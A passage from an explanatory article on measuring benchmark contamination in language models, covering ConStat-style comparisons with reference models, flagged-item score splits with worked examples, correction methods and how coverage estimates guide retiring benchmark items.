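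The amount of exposure may explain the disagreement. All the texts inserted into Hubble's corpora, including books and biographies, made up at most 0.08% of the tokens. In the experiment that Spiesberger and colleagues designed to be realistic, near-duplicates of MuSR items made up 5% of the fine-tuning examples, and Olmo 3 was trained on them ten times. It then scored 11.4 points higher on the other half of MuSR than a model fine-tuned without the near-duplicates, although part of that difference arose because the second model's accuracy fell.

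Researchers also disagree about whether *h* is inflation. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, treat such gains as ordinary learning that needs no correction. Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow if it does not extend to similar benchmarks. By that standard, MBPP's gain looks genuine, since accuracy on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, rose from 55% to 67%. MuSR's gain looks shallow, but the evidence is weak because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the comparison benchmark throughout.

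### Measuring inflation without estimating presence

Instead of estimating whether a benchmark was in the corpus, an evaluator can test the model on items it has not seen. The easiest way is to reword the benchmark. *MathConstruct* (2025), a set of problems adapted from mathematics competitions, used GPT-4o to rephrase its problems and compared 12 models on both versions. Scores nearly matched for every model except o1-mini, which scored 4.0 ± 3.6 points higher on the original wording. One such result among 12 models could easily be chance.

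Rewording removes only part of the inflation, because a model that has learned an item's answer may still produce it when the item is worded differently. Newly written questions of the same kind, such as GSM1k for GSM8K, avoid this problem. But if the new questions are slightly harder, every model will score lower on them, and an uncontaminated model will look contaminated.

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, deal with differences in difficulty by using other models as a yardstick. Their method works as follows:

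1. Test a set of reference models on the original benchmark and on a comparison set, which may be reworded items, new items or another benchmark for the same skill.
2. Rank the models' scores on each set separately, pair scores of equal rank, and fit a smooth curve through the pairs. The curve converts a score on the comparison set into the expected score on the original.
3. Test the model under study on both sets, and subtract its expected score on the original from its actual one.
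4. Repeat the calculation on random resamples of the models and items to see how much the difference could owe to chance.

In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the comparison set, which for the reference models corresponds to 37% on the original benchmark. The model scores 72% on the original benchmark, so the estimated inflation is 35 percentage points.

They checked the method on 61 models that they had fine-tuned on benchmark items or rewordings of them. Using new items for comparison, the method detected 98% of these models. They had trained each model on only half of a benchmark, so they could measure the true effect as the gap between its scores on the two halves. The estimates followed this gap closely (*r*² = 0.94). On GSM8K, the estimated effect was on average 2.28 times as large with new items as with reworded ones, so a rewording test would have detected less than half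 of the inflation in those models.

Dekoninck and colleagues then examined 20 models from well-known developers. None did significantly worse on reworded items than on the originals. Using new items, they estimated that scores were inflated by about 8 points for Mistral 7B on GSM8K and for Llama 3 70B on ARC's science questions.

The correction for difficulty works only if the difference in difficulty between the benchmark and the comparison set is the same for the model under study as for the reference models. This condition probably failed for Microsoft's Phi-2, whose estimated inflation on GSM8K was 39 points when the comparison set was MathQA, a multiple-choice benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that Phi-2, a small model trained to reason in steps, did badly on MathQA because it had to answer with a single token. New items in the original format reduce this risk, but a language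 model wrote the ones ConStat used, and they may be easier for that model than for others.

The reference models may be contaminated too. If they had all gained 10 points from the original benchmark and the model under study had gained 12, the method would give an estimate of about 2. Clean replacements are scarce. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) looked for them among 12 models and 11 benchmarks. For nine of the benchmarks, none of the models had finished training before the benchmark came out.

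A positive result does not show that any item was in the corpus. Three models at the top of a public leaderboard had GSM8K scores inflated by about 7 points, possibly because people tried many variants and kept those that scored best. The cause may not matter for judging a score, but such a result does not measure coverage.

### Splitting the score into flagged and unflagged items

If a presence test has flagged some items, an evaluator can compare the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the rest. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) defines the estimated performance gain as the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on the unflagged items. If the flags are perfect and the present items are no easier than the others, this difference equals coverage times gain.

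Singh and colleagues could search the training data of the models they studied. For the largest Llama 1 model, they estimated that contamination added 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. On two other benchmarks, COPA and SIQA, they flagged up to half of the items as contaminated and found no gain. Meta used the same approach in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and estimated that 52% of Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, was contaminated, but that this had virtually no effect on the score. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) also found that contamination did not consistently raise scores.

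These estimates are only as good as the flags. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 400 of them in the corpus, and the model gets 70% of the present items right and 50% of the absent ones. Its score is 58%, and the true inflation is 8 points. A test with a sensitivity of 0.40 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 divides the items like this:

| | Present | Absent | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 30 | 66.8% |
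| Unflagged | 240 | 570 | 55.9% |

The estimated performance gain is 58 − 55.9, or about 2 points. The method misses three-quarters of the inflation because 240 of the items it treats as clean are in the corpus.

An evaluator who knows coverage and the test's error rates can correct for this. Present items make up 84.2% of the flagged group and 29.6% of the unflagged group, so the gain on present items is

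(66.8 − 55.9) / (0.842 − 0.296) = 20 points

and 40% of that is the correct 8. Even with exact error rates, the gain has a margin of about 14 points either way. The calculation also assumes that flagged present items gained no more than the ones the test missed. Items with many copies are both easier to flag and more helpful to the model, so the true figure is probably lower.

A test that tends to flag easy items can produce the same pattern without contamination. Suppose none of the 1,000 items is in the corpus, and the model gets 80% of the 500 easy items right and 40% of the 500 hard ones. If the test wrongly flags 15% of the easy items and 5% of the hard ones, accuracy is 70% on the flagged items and 58.9% on the others, an 11-point gap like the one in the contaminated example.

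Choosing the threshold based on the test's results adds to this problem. Singh and colleagues pick the threshold that gives the most statistically significant gain, and acknowledge that a wide search could favour measures that merely flag easy items. Braun suggests estimating each item's difficulty from the share of older or verifiably clean models that answer it correctly, then comparing high-scoring and low-scoring items of equal difficulty.

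The contaminated items may also be the hard ones. Wei, Li and colleagues used the Hubble models to simulate tests of 500 MMLU questions, 30% of them contaminated. They compared the uncorrected score with two corrections. One gives less weight to items that are probably contaminated. The other replaces the results on those items with a prediction, based on another model's answers, of how the model would have done without the copies. These are the typical errors in points when the contaminated items had 64 or 256 copies:

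| Contaminated items | No correction | Less weight | Predicted results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy ones | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard ones | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

Both corrections made the estimate much worse when the contaminated items were easy ones, most of which the model would have got right anyway. The researchers propose that developers deliberately insert some test items at known rates to calibrate the corrections. About ten such items were enough to calibrate the estimate of which items were contaminated. If developers published the list of inserted items, outsiders would also have reference items known to be in the corpus.

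### Where an estimate of coverage helps

Coverage helps a benchmark's creators decide which items to retire. In the example with 400 present items, removing the 190 flagged items would lower coverage only from 40% to 30%, so the shorter benchmark would still need replacing. Retiring a whole stratum can work better. The earlier benchmark with 300 old exam questions and 700 new ones would go from 34% coverage to 10% if its creators dropped the exam questions. Scores on the remaining items would not be comparable with old scores on the full set, so the creators would have to test older models again.

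A coverage estimate also helps in choosing between benchmarks. Suppose one model leads another by 4 points on a benchmark, and 3% of the items were in the leader's corpus. Those copies can explain at most 3 points of the lead, unless training on them also helped with the absent items. If coverage were 60%, the copies could explain all of the lead or none of it, and the evaluator would do better to spend the remaining effort on new questions than on refining the coverage estimate.
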